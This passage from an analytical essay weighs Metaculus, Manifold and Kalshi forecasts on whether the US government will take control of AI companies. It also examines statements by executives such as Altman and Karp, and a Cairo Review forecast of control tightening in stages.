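Metaculus, which combines probabilities that its users submit, has a question titled *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). Its deadline is the end of 2028, the same as in the sceptics' forecast. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions such as *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*. Kalshi is an exchange where people bet real money. PredictMarketCap (2026), a site that tracks prediction markets, recorded a Kalshi price of 37 percent on March 18 for the government taking "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030. Octagon AI, another tracking site, recorded 40 percent later in the spring.

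| Site | What has to happen | By the end of | Participants | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The US government takes control of any US AI company or project | 2028 | 111 | 23% in mid-2026, up from 20% in late 2025 |
| Metaculus | A government project develops the first AGI | No deadline | 97 | 11% in 2026 |
| Kalshi, from Octagon AI | The US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project | 2029 | 419 contracts traded | 40% in spring 2026 |
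| Manifold | The US government takes control of OpenAI or its major technologies | 2029 | 88 | 21% in early 2026, down from 37% in late 2024 |
| Manifold | The US government functionally seizes control of Anthropic | 2027 | 4 | 14% in spring 2026 |
| Manifold | "Hard nationalization" of any frontier AI company | 2029 | 9 | 47% in 2025 |
| Manifold | "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company | 2029 | 9 | 78% in 2025 |
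| Manifold | A Manhattan Project for AGI on Aschenbrenner's lines | 2028 | 42 | 35% in early 2025, down from 40% in late 2024 |

The Metaculus forecast of 23 percent is the most useful because it has the right deadline and the most participants. But it covers any part of the government and any American AI company, while the sceptics' forecast is about security agencies and leading labs. If the workshop's 46 percent share for military and intelligence control also applied to the Metaculus forecast, the chance of such control would be about 11 percent (0.23 × 0.46). This estimate is rough because both inputs are guesses, but the remaining markets are too small to improve on it.

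Kalshi's 40 percent looks high by comparison, even allowing for its later deadline. If the chance is the same every year, 23 percent by the end of 2028 implies about 31 percent by the end of 2029. But the Kalshi price is weak evidence. Each contract pays one dollar, so 419 contracts put at most $419 at stake. In April the price fell by nine points and recovered two days later for no obvious reason.

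The Manifold price for Aschenbrenner's project is harder to believe. The market resolves yes only if, before 2029, at least 200 researchers move to a secure site and the project spends a trillion dollars on computing power. That sum is more than the five biggest spenders' combined capital expenditure in 2026. Yet Manifold traders gave this a higher probability than Metaculus users later gave any kind of government control. One trader objected that the conditions were "very high" and bet against it.

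Forecasts are much higher when the question is worded more loosely. Seven traders on Manifold gave a 77 percent chance that the United States or China would create a public AI "Manhattan Project" by 2030, but a single investment of $10 billion, less than the five companies spend in a week, would count as one.

Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users a similar question, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* Their median date was November 2027 in late 2025 and February 2028 in 2026, when there were 91 forecasts. Metaculus users give only an 11 percent chance that a government project will develop the first AGI, even though they expect a huge project so soon. The two forecasts are compatible if a government starts its own project but leaves the private labs alone, and one of those labs develops AGI first.

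Forecasters may also be responding to the same few essays as everyone else. The probability on Manifold's OpenAI market jumped by 15 percent when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. His arguments may well justify that increase, but if the market moved because of them, it is not independent evidence that he is right.

### Same events, opposite answers

Suppose Anna and Ben both expect that by the end of 2028 OpenAI will need the NSA's permission to release a new model, while private investors still own all its shares. They could still disagree about whether the government will nationalize OpenAI. Anna says no because she takes the word to mean ownership, while Ben says yes because he thinks whoever decides on releases controls the company. Neither is predicting a takeover, since a veto over releases is only gatekeeping.

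The markets differ in the same way. Manifold's "hard nationalization" requires the government to own most of a company or to control it comprehensively, for example by making all its staff federal employees and classifying all its research. Anna would accept that definition. Ben would prefer Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, which counts the power to override the company's leaders on the "deployment of AI models". On a literal reading, the Commerce Department exercised that power in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Another Manifold market on Anthropic has a higher bar and excludes cases in which the government merely uses the company's models as a client.

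The definition of "soft nationalization" is even looser. A permanent government liaison with broad oversight of a lab, plus federal cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's, would meet it. The same nine or so traders gave soft nationalization a 78 percent chance and hard nationalization a 47 percent chance, so changing the definition changed the estimate by 31 points.

### What executives say and what they want

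OpenAI's Sam Altman took questions on X the weekend after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic expired. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he said nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". He also said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, and he called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important".

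Altman was not a neutral observer. OpenAI had just announced its own Pentagon deal, so he had reason to present cooperation as an alternative to seizure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, also says Altman had privately pitched a government stake to officials well before Senator Sanders proposed one in June. He could want the government to be a shareholder without expecting it to run his company.

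A developer asked Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. "No," she replied, adding, "We control which models we deploy." Her answer is useful evidence of what OpenAI thought it had signed, but it is little evidence of what officials would do if they badly wanted the model, because Anthropic also believed its contract protected it.

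Alex Karp of Palantir has given the loudest warnings of nationalization. At a conference held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said that an industry that took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military would be nationalized. Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that Elon Musk replied "Good point" on social media. In June Karp told the technology show TBPN that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs. Palantir sells software to the military and intelligence agencies and would benefit if other companies took his advice to cooperate with them.

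Karp's warnings are also conditional. He wants technology companies to behave differently so that nationalization doesn't happen, and in June he urged them to stop blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes. Sanders and his allies had momentum that week as they pushed his plan for public ownership. Karp could be right about them without the NSA gaining any more control over the labs.

David Sacks, the former AI czar, opposed that plan. Lichtenberg quotes his warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". A few hours later, President Trump endorsed the idea of public stakes. Sacks had influenced the June executive order only days before, so an insider who wins one argument with the White House can lose another within days.

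Wong and Shroff, who drew on about a dozen interviews for their April 2026 article in The Atlantic, found that AI companies were starting to consider that they might cease to exist. They write that the idea was mostly theoretical until recently and that Aschenbrenner may have foreseen what was coming. Their reporting is good evidence that the industry takes the risk seriously, but companies also prepare for unlikely events, so it doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

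### Stages short of seizure

The Cairo Review published the most detailed qualitative forecast in June 2026. It expects Washington to tighten its hold in stages:

1. Officials gain visibility through reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters.
2. They start to set conditions. They get access to training runs, have a say over risky releases and restrict who may use certain models.
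3. They bring the labs into government operations through classified development, secure facilities and government-directed use of computing capacity.

Formal nationalization becomes a serious option only after a crisis, or if measures short of it fail to satisfy the government. Otherwise the labs stay private and come to resemble defence contractors.

The forecast is sceptical about ownership, but its last stage could amount to direction if a security agency decided how a lab used most of its computers. Someone who accepts the whole forecast should therefore not expect a seizure, but can't rule out a takeover of this kind.

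The article names four things that could push Washington towards the last stage or beyond it. One is a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, as Mythos arguably did in hacking. Another is military dependence on the models, and the NSA's loss of Mythos 5 in the summer showed some of that dependence. The other two are a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, and a major training run or release that officials learn about too late.

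The Cairo Review article gives no probabilities and few dates, so its forecasts are hard to prove wrong. It predicted that future incidents would probably end the confusion over who may block a release. By December that looked too confident, because the August testing framework put no single agency in charge and the pact that followed the summer's hacking incidents did not settle the question. The article did better when it predicted that control would grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation.

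Aschenbrenner's forecast has clearer dates. In the passage that Manifold traders bet on, he wrote that the mood in Washington would turn sombre "around 26/27 or so", that officials would begin to ask whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and that the project would be under way "by late 26/27/28". The question has come up, but the project has not visibly begun. December 2026 is only the start of the period he gave, and the Metaculus median of February 2028 falls well inside it.
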